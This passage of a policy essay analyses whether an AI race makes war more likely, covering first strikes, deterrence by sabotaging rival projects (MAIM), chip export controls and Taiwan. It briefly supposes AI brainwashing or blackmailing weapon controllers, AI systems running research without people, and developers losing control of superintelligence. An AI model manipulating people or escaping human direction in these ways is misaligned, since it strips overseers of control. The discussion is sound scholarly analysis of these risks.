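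The defender can also make the problem harder. It can build decoys, and Fearon cites Edward Geist, who studies AI and nuclear war, as arguing that no computer could combine the data from enough sensors to see through them all. The defender can keep nuclear weapons on the seabed or in orbit, or put missile submarines in a lake such as Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels can't follow. Better missile defences would encourage it to smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled weapons into a hostile great power. In 2025 it attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones it had sneaked into the country.

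Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI learns to brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he adds that people might then have more urgent problems than nuclear strategy. He also complains that some writers play "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. No defence will be good enough if a writer may give AI any power that physics allows.

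Fearon is persuasive about a perfect first strike, but much depends on how fast each side can build. Submarines take years, and if an intelligence explosion packed decades of military research into a few years, American sensors might improve faster than China could rebuild its forces. Fearon replies that new weapons also need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions by organisations, and that AI can't speed up all of these. This is a good answer for a fleet of interceptors but a weaker one for a cyberattack, which needs few factories. He thinks a cyberattack could disable China's nuclear command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

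If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to race. But the countermeasures that would keep China safe are also dangerous. If great powers hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, the situation might be stable, but an accident or a theft could be catastrophic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

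### Would China believe an American promise?

In the example, the rising state has to promise its rival about 3.5 of the later prize, but once it is strong it can force the rival to accept 0.4. It would gain about 3.1 by breaking the promise, so the promise is believable only if the rising state would lose more than that by breaking it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could make such a promise about AI. They want it to assure other countries that it would never engage in "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten another country's survival. This is difficult because a penalty that would restrain America today might have little effect once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. Leaders also change, so a president who sincerely intends restraint can't guarantee that the next one will, or even that great power won't change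 his own intentions.

Governments often make promises in public because breaking them would be embarrassing, which makes the promises more believable. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if America gained from it. Governments usually hold each other to their word because they will need each other again, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need anyone.

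They therefore also consider steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how their models behave, or chip designers could build in limits on what AI systems can do. Some of these options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They conclude that a believable promise is hard to make if everyone is certain that only America will have the new capabilities, though large policy changes combined with technical breakthroughs might make one possible.

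Fearon suggests that a rising state can instead give away part of its new strength, as European powers once did when they gained territory and allowed their rivals "compensation". The equivalent in AI would be for America to share computing power or models with China, so that the gap never became decisive. This is the opposite of export controls, and supporters of a Western lead would object that it gives a dictatorship the technology they want to keep from it.

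China may not need complete reassurance. As Patell and Guest point out, Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is on course to get one, and that America would use it against them. Suppose they think each has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 12.5 percent, just below the 14 percent at which the state in the example keeps the peace. At 60 percent each, it is about 22 percent, and that state attacks. Whether there is a war could therefore depend on modest reassurance or a few boastful speeches in Washington.

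### Do leaders believe that AI will transform the balance of power?

In another Perry World House essay, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how fast it is coming. He suggests that China's leaders might not be interested in attacking. They might be happy to let America build AGI first, then steal or copy it and put it to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

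*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

This second finding raises the question of whether the United States would attack, because it is the country most likely to get a monopoly. There are good reasons to expect the leader to be the greater danger. It would know what AGI can do, which its rivals could only guess. AGI might also make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. American leaders who had gained a large lead and saw China catching up would be in the position of the declining state in the example, but with better weapons. Amodei and Aschenbrenner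 want America to negotiate from strength at that point, but its generals might prefer to attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first recommended more aggressive action, and the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures to take it. An exercise can't show what leaders would do with real lives at stake, but it suggests that belief in a decisive advantage pushes people towards drastic measures.

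Drawing on Burdette and Demelash's work, the newsletter Import AI argues that warning governments about the power of AI may make an attack more likely, but keeping leaders ignorant would leave them unprepared. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, thinks the warnings are mostly hype from companies and defence contractors that profit from them. He put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, a confidence that is hard to defend given AI's progress since then. His suspicion of the motives is more useful, because if leaders went to war over a decisive advantage that was never possible, the people who had persuaded them to expect it would bear some of the blame.

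### What states did when a rival was close to the bomb

No state has yet attacked another to stop an AI project, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Conditions favoured an attack. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. Israel's leaders were convinced that the threat was real, and they would not have trusted any promise from Saddam Hussein. The raid did not start a wider war, but Iraq continued to seek a bomb through a much larger secret programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War.

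The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of attacking. President Johnson's advisers decided against a strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. China did not use its weapons to dominate Asia over the next six decades, so the advisers were right to expect only a small shift in power.

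The closest call came in October 1962, when the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready. He ordered a naval blockade instead, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons, which made an attack much more dangerous than the advisers who favoured it had believed.

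The pattern in these cases is mildly reassuring. Israel struck a country that couldn't hit back hard, and the United States held back when the danger of a wider war was greater or the gain was small. China today has a large and growing nuclear force, as does the United States. But three cases are few, and leaders in each understood the weapon they were dealing with. The bargain over Cuba also worked partly because American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving, whereas a photograph couldn't show that a laboratory had deleted an AI model.

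### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the fear of attack to prevent an AI race. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and models it on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, when the paper came out.

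Under MAIM, a country that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because it would threaten their survival if it succeeded and everyone's if its developers lost control of the AI. The rivals might start by covertly spoiling a training run and go as far as firing missiles at data centres. Knowing this, no country makes the attempt, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

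Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other how they would respond to particular steps, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

If nuclear deterrents are as strong as Fearon argues, one motive for sabotage is weaker, but it doesn't disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI could produce weapons that don't threaten nuclear forces but still give sweeping advantages, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's power grid and other infrastructure. China might want to stop a rival from getting such a weapon even if its own missiles were safe.

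### Why threatened sabotage might not deter

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. Some of their points build on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). The table gives the main differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence.

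| What deterrence needs | With nuclear weapons | With AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, so no single step is plainly too far |
| Early detection | Governments can see missiles coming | Developers might hide a project, or rivals might misjudge what it can do |
| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to punish | An AI-run cyberattack could imitate another country's methods |
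| A response that works | Surviving weapons can devastate the attacker | Developers can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have accepted any such rules |

They also doubt that China would dare to carry out the threat. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then fear the risk of nuclear war more than the risk of American domination. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat.

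In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a *Superintelligence Strategy* author answered the point about a clear line by suggesting that governments could forbid a "recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. The author argued that a recursion would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Another comment similarly defended the proposal as a whole. It granted that MAIM would be less stable than MAD, but argued that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and could agree to keep projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

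Wildeford and Delaney had also questioned whether any country would get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja describe a recursion as the most plausible way for one country to do so. A recursion could turn a short lead into a decisive one. They add that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that American promises would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states could deliberately build trust.

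The case for MAIM answers the objection about domination well, but it is weaker on whether there is a clear line. Companies are already handing over AI research to AI a little at a time, which is the gradual approach to a forbidden line that Wildeford and Delaney warned about. If people still choose the experiments but AI systems do nearly all the work, China might say the laboratory has started a recursion while the company says it hasn't, and both could be sincere.

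MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that using force against dangerous projects makes sense only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress, and if interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. The paper sets out changes the proposal would need before it could deter anyone. The line for using force would have to come early enough for a government to notice, argue about the evidence, issue a warning and act before the AI became too powerful to stop. If rivals drew it at the start of a three-month recursion, they would have very little time to do all this.

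Even if an attack succeeded, it might also make the next project harder to find. After the raid on Osirak, Iraq made its nuclear programme larger and hid it better. A country whose data centres had been sabotaged would probably do the same, by spreading its computing power over many sites or moving it underground. MAIM could then delay a race for a year or two and leave both countries angrier and less able to watch each other.

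The threat also depends on governments being able to give orders to developers, but private companies make many of the important decisions about American AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Delaney, argues that Washington would probably take more control if China began to sabotage projects. That seems likely, but it means the threat might have to fail once before Washington had enough control to comply with it.

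Supporters of a Western lead have their own reason to reject MAIM. If it worked, neither country would ever gain a decisive advantage, and America would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. People who think any country with such power would be dangerous see preventing that advantage as MAIM's main attraction.

### Protecting a project or leaving it exposed

The United States could try to make its projects very hard to attack instead of relying on vulnerability. In the invented example, the declining state fights because it has an even chance of winning now. If its rival's defences cut that chance below 0.19, fighting would be worth less than 1.4 and the declining state would keep the peace.

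Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Protection works even if the rival doesn't believe what the defender says. But he warns in his essay for Perry World House that an attacker can choose among laboratories, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them. Protecting most of these is of little use if one weak point remains, and the defender has to pay for the protection in advance. Threatening retaliation is cheaper, because America already has the forces, but it deters only an attacker who expects to be identified. A quiet cyberattack or an apparent accident at a power station might never be traced.

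In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the arrival of AGI safely whoever built it first. A country that expected to survive a rival's success would have less reason to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive attack. These measures would be useful under almost any policy, though they would do little to slow the race.

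Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, under which America leaves them exposed so that it can't bid for dominance without China's consent. Full protection would leave China no reason to attack, because it couldn't stop the bid. Partial protection is the most dangerous. In the example, defences that cut the declining state's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3 leave fighting worth 2.5, which is still more than peace. If that state can also see that the defences will be finished next year, it has another reason to attack now.

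## Do chip restrictions make war over Taiwan more likely?

A government that wanted to cripple American AI could attack the factories that make its chips instead of the data centres that use them. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, across a strait from mainland China that is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The China scholar Eyck Freymann said in an interview carried by UALR Public Radio (2026) that Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's advanced chips and 99 percent of the Nvidia chips that train leading AI models. One company, TSMC, runs nearly all the most advanced plants.

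Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and might fight to defend it, so an invasion could start a great-power war. Beijing's claim is much older than the AI industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, President Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification and wants it regardless of economic benefit. Chip restrictions would not be the root cause of a war over Taiwan, but they could make Chinese leaders more or less willing to start one.

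### How the controls changed between 2022 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad chip restrictions on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell in China. A year later the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lowered the limits to cover those chips too. In December 2024 the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment, the fast memory that AI chips need, and some products that foreign companies make with American technology.

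The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system. After meeting Xi that autumn, Trump promised to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line but still powerful enough to train advanced models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the promise into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but would now judge each application separately. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer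 must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Washington also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

Beijing then did much of the restricting itself. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under China's own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large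 imports. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended in October.

Meanwhile Washington was tightening its chip restrictions again. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described a new rule against Chinese companies' practice of renting American chips in foreign data centres. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that offered this service, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump said his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

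The new rule took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H200 chip scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. Leading models need many times that number.

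These were the main rules at the start of December 2026.

| What a Chinese company wants | American rule |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips in China | Needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| H200s shipped from the United States to China | Officials judge each application, subject to the conditions of January 2026 |
| Advanced chips for its own data centre in a third country | Needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
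| Large amounts of computing power rented from a foreign data centre | The chips need a licence, and existing data centres have 90 days to get one |
| Advanced chipmaking equipment or fast memory | Needs a licence under the rules of 2022 to 2024 |

Companies had begun to doubt whether the licence requirement in the third-countries row still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from June confirming that it covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate outside the United States. The November rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, although it exempts many American-owned buyers.

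Congress may soon go further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Another would require companies to track chips after export, and a third would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. None had become law by 5 December.

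### What China would lose if the factories stopped

People in Taiwan often call their chip industry a "silicon shield". Both China and the United States need the chips, so neither should want a war that would stop production. Export controls could weaken this shield, because China would lose less if a war destroyed factories that were barred from selling to it.

Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan's factories are worth 10 to the United States and 4 to China. If a war destroyed them, America would lose 6 more than China. If chip controls first cut the factories' value to China from 4 to 1, China would lose only 1 in the war, and America would lose 9 more than China. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about the AI race might then see destroying the factories as a way to catch up.

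This argument doesn't depend on an invasion, because China could stop production with missiles, sabotage or a blockade. It is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's fear of a limited attack on chip factories. Such an attempt to stop production is the most direct way AI competition could lead to fighting over Taiwan.

But the controls cover only a small part of the trade. China still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and other goods, and a war would cut off those chips along with many other imports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are also considering a ban on using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make advanced chips for companies such as Huawei and Alibaba. This would reduce China's stake in Taiwan's most advanced plants, and the Council points out that it would be a strange plan for a government that wanted Taiwan for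 its factories. The plan is partly a response to American restrictions, though, so the restrictions may have reduced China's stake too.

America's stake in Taiwan is growing. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029, but the Council doubts that new American plants will make much difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. This dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, which may deter China. It also means a strike on a few factories there could do enormous damage to American AI.

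### What China expects to be able to buy

China's leaders may care less about what they can buy today than about what they will be able to buy in ten years. In 1996 the political scientist Dale Copeland proposed a theory of trade expectations to explain why trade sometimes keeps the peace and sometimes doesn't. Liberal theorists emphasise what a country gains from trade, while realists emphasise how badly it would suffer if a supplier cut it off. Copeland argued that a dependent country has a strong reason for peace if it expects trade to continue, but that the same dependence can become a reason for war if it expects to lose access.

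Suppose a country gains 4 from trade but loses 8 if its supplier cuts it off. If trade continues with probability *p*, peace is worth

4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 8

The country would lose 7 by going to war, but it would keep the gain of 4 if it captured the supply. War would then be worth −3, so the country prefers peace only when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. Peace is worth 2.8 to the country when *p* is 90 percent and −5.6 when *p* is 20 percent.

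Two changes would remove the reason to fight. If a country depended less on the supply, so that losing it cost only 2, it would never choose war, because even certain exclusion would be better than the −3 from war. A country that couldn't capture a working supply would never choose war either, because war would cost it 7 on top of the 8 it lost from the cut-off, or 15 in total, while certain exclusion under peace would cost only 8.

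On this theory, how long China expects the controls to last matters as much as how strict they are. A president can relax a regulation after a summit, as Trump did with the H200, but a law is harder to undo. The three bills could therefore lead China to expect longer-lasting controls, even if they changed little in the short run. When congressional leaders first moved to add the bills to the defence bill in July, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

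China's handling of the H200 suggests that it already doubts it can rely on imported chips. Chinese companies need more computing power, yet their government has kept out most of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. It would probably have let them in if it trusted the supply to last. Beijing has responded to its doubts by developing its own chip industry, and if that works, China will depend less on foreign chips and have less reason to fight for them. Under Copeland's theory, the risk of war would be greatest before then, while China still needs the imports and expects to lose them.

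### The oil embargo of 1941

Critics of the controls often compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan, the best-known case of an embargo followed by war. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. On 24 July 1941 President Roosevelt publicly explained that America had kept selling Japan oil because a cutoff would probably have led Japan to attack the oil-rich Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, a year earlier.

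In July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Some historians think he meant to keep allowing limited oil sales, but officials refused to release the money to pay for them. Britain and the Dutch authorities joined the embargo. Japan had enough oil for about two years, and less if it went to war. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect its advance into Southeast Asia, and within a few months it had captured the Dutch East Indies.

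The oil embargo on Japan resembles the chip controls in several ways. The United States is again restricting something that a rival needs and can't yet make well enough for itself. The Netherlands is again a partner, this time because a Dutch company makes the best chipmaking machines. As before, a major source of supply lies in nearby territory that the rival might seize. Japanese leaders also saw that American shipbuilding would soon leave their navy far behind, which gave them a motive for preventive war in addition to their need for oil.

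The chip restrictions differ from the oil embargo on Japan more than they resemble it. Oil powered Japan's ships, aircraft and much of its economy, and the country used up some of its reserves every day, whereas a chip keeps working for years. China can add new chips to those it has, make some of its own and run its economy without the most advanced ones, so it faces no deadline to fight or give in. The embargo was also part of a wider conflict. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States wanted it to withdraw. Washington hasn't asked Beijing to give up any territory in return for chips.

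Unlike China today, Japan in 1941 did not have to consider nuclear retaliation. China has also let hundreds of thousands of advanced chips sit in Hong Kong, whereas Japan did not leave American oil in storage, so China is not yet as desperate for chips as Japan was for fuel.

Some controls would be more like the oil embargo than others. Refusing to service China's chipmaking machines would be more dangerous than refusing to sell it new chips, which leaves it with the chips and machines it already owns. Without servicing, the machines would gradually break down, and Chinese leaders would see their production shrinking. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the bill on equipment so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. The danger would then depend largely on how often Washington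 gave permission.

### Why captured factories might be useless

An oil field usually keeps producing after an invader captures it, but an advanced chip factory might not. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that this makes chips a much better protection against war than oil or farmland. No country controls the whole process of making advanced chips. Design software comes from the United States, South Korea and Europe, special chemicals come from Japan, and ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If China captured TSMC's plants, their suppliers could stop deliveries and repairs. Engineers might also flee, and the fighting could wreck the equipment.

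Pham and Scholten grant that if TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, the plants would be a reason to invade. The plants' dependence on companies that China can't conquer protects them. In the trade example, this dependence lowers the value of a war from −3 to −15.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, an academic study, uses a method called qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers record which conditions were present in each international crisis and look for combinations that regularly go with a particular outcome. Pham and Scholten report that trade still deters military conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. A country that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable optical parts has a stronger position than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel.

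This may help explain why earlier studies of trade disagreed. In 1996 Katherine Barbieri found that between 1870 and 1938, pairs of countries with extensive trade ties were more likely to have military disputes. A year later John Oneal and Bruce Russett found the opposite for 1950 to 1985. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that extensive trade doesn't always prevent war. Russia sold Europe a great deal of oil and gas, but it could sell much of the oil elsewhere.

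The new study can't settle the question for Taiwan. It compares crises, so it provides little evidence about whether trade prevents them from starting. Countries linked by complex supply chains also tend to be rich and to share allies, which might explain why they avoid war. No earlier crisis was much like the present one, in which a nuclear power has lost access to the best chips, which are made by a small neighbour.

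The study's implications for export controls are also unclear. Foreign dependence can discourage an attack because China might fear losing supplies it still receives, or because it might realise that it couldn't run the captured factories. Controls weaken the fear of losing supplies, since Washington can't threaten to stop a sale it has already banned. ASML has never sold China its extreme ultraviolet machines, so China would not lose them in a war. China still buys older machines from ASML, which expects the country to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. To preserve the deterrent that Pham and Scholten describe, Washington would want to continue this trade, which supporters of the equipment bill want to restrict.

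Controls would make captured factories easier to run only if they pushed China into replacing the foreign suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. If China could one day supply the whole process itself, it might be able to keep captured plants running, but it would also be able to make advanced chips at home and would need Taiwan's less.

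Pham and Scholten have a strong reply to the fear that China would invade Taiwan to take its chip industry. Their reply to the fear that China would destroy the industry is weaker, because a government that wanted to deprive America of the factories could target them even if it couldn't use them itself.

### Controls as a limit on military power

Supporters of chip restrictions think the restrictions make war less likely by weakening China's armed forces. Military AI could help find ships, guide drones and plan attacks, all of which would matter in an invasion of Taiwan. If the restrictions keep China behind in these areas, its leaders should be less confident of winning. Anthropic's argument that an AI lead deters aggression depends partly on this.

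Chip restrictions may have little effect on a war in the next few years. Missiles, ships and radars mostly use older chips that China can make itself. An army also needs far fewer advanced chips than a national AI industry does, so China could supply its army first from whatever it produces or smuggles in. Military planners would also face the delays that Jeffrey Ding describes.

If AI transforms war quickly, chip controls matter much more, but effective controls would also give China the motive for preventive war that Fearon describes. They could deter an attack on Taiwan or hasten one, depending partly on whether Chinese leaders think they could win now, which nobody outside the leadership knows.

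### What Cold War controls achieved

The United States has restricted technology sales to a rival superpower before. In 1949 it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) with most of its NATO allies, and Japan later joined. Members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers and advanced machine tools. A related body covered China. CoCom lasted until 1994.

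*Hard Then, Harder Now* examines how well the technology embargo against the Soviet Union worked. In 1978 the head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA found that poor enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who wrote the leading study of how the Soviets acquired Western technology, concluded only that the embargo "probably" held back their military development.

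CoCom's best-known failure came to light in 1987. American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets machines for making better propellers. The United States had enough influence over its allies to create CoCom but could not make every company follow the rules.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that the China controls will run into the same problems as CoCom's Cold War controls. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a high fence around it. CoCom's lists also began small, but they grew because almost any advanced technology can have a military use and politicians wanted to look tough. Longer lists were harder to enforce and annoyed the allies whose companies lost sales. The rules of the past four years have spread similarly, from chips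 to memory, then to foreign data centres and sales in friendly countries.

The comparison also gives reason to doubt that the controls will keep China far behind. The Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy was bad at using new technology, including technology it stole, whereas Chinese companies are good at using it. After American sanctions during the first Trump administration, Huawei developed its own operating system and came back arguably stronger. The Soviet Union also remained militarily dangerous for four decades despite its inferior electronics.

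America and the Soviet Union never went to war during 45 years of CoCom export controls, but this is weak evidence that chip controls are safe. The two countries traded very little, so the Soviets had few commercial ties to lose, and the West's best factories weren't on territory that Moscow claimed. Conflict can also cause controls. American officials pressed for wider restrictions after the Korean War began and again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so simply comparing years of strict and loose controls could make controls look like a cause of tension when they were a result of it.

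### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

There is reasonable evidence that the controls leave China with less computing power. Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites observers who say that equipment shortages have caused bottlenecks for Chinese chipmakers and reduced the share of their chips that work. Chinese AI companies also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or risk buying smuggled ones, which suggests that they can't get enough chips of that quality at home. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that money had never been his company's problem but that the ban on advanced chips was.

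How far the controls hold back Chinese models is much less certain. Chinese developers released Kimi K3 and other strong models after nearly four years of restrictions, and most estimates still put the American lead at months. Supporters can argue that China would have caught up without the controls, and critics can argue that Chinese companies responded by becoming more efficient. Both might be right, since nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips. Smuggling and overseas chip rental have also made the controls looser in practice than on paper.

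The November rule could be a better test. If Chinese companies relied heavily on foreign data centres, their progress should slow noticeably in 2027. If it doesn't, rented chips were probably less important than Anthropic believes, or the companies found another way to get chips.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who says even the best chip controls only "throw sand in the gears". The controls could delay China for several years but eventually leave it with a stronger chip industry of its own, so their value depends on how soon AI becomes extremely powerful.

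### How thin the evidence about war is

None of this evidence shows that the controls make war more or less likely. Both views rest on theories about how leaders think, one famous embargo, and studies of crises that had little to do with chips.

The record since 2022 offers a little evidence of how Beijing reacts to technology restrictions. So far it has responded with economic measures. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic and military products. Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American rule until 9 November 2026. The dispute was serious, but each side had something to trade and neither threatened to use force over it.

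China's largest military exercises around Taiwan mostly followed political events. The August 2022 exercises followed a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and came two months before the first broad chip controls. Others followed a 2023 meeting between Taiwan's president and Pelosi's successor, and the inauguration of a new Taiwanese president in 2024. Xi's warning to Trump in May 2026 was also about Taiwan's status. This suggests that chips are not usually what brings China closest to using force. But exercises are a poor guide to how China's leaders would decide whether to invade, and those leaders might not announce that a loss of chips had influenced their decision.

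Four years without a war are only weak evidence that the controls haven't raised the risk of one. If the chance of war over Taiwan was 1 percent a year before the controls and the controls doubled it to 2 percent, the chance of four peaceful years would fall only from about 96 percent to 92 percent.

Neither critics nor supporters can show whether the controls have made an invasion more likely or deterred one. A government can still choose restrictions that put less pressure on China to act soon. For instance, it could continue to let companies repair machines that China already owns and sell China ordinary chips. A ban that Congress had to renew every 18 months would also give Chinese leaders less reason than a permanent ban to conclude that they will never have access again.

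## Would a state-run AI project raise the risk of war?

Unlike chip restrictions, which are meant to slow China's AI development, state control would change who develops AI in the United States. Its effect on the risk of war depends partly on how much control the government takes.

### From directing companies to owning them

Under full nationalization, the government would own the leading AI companies. Ackerman calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Adam Thierer argues against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control.

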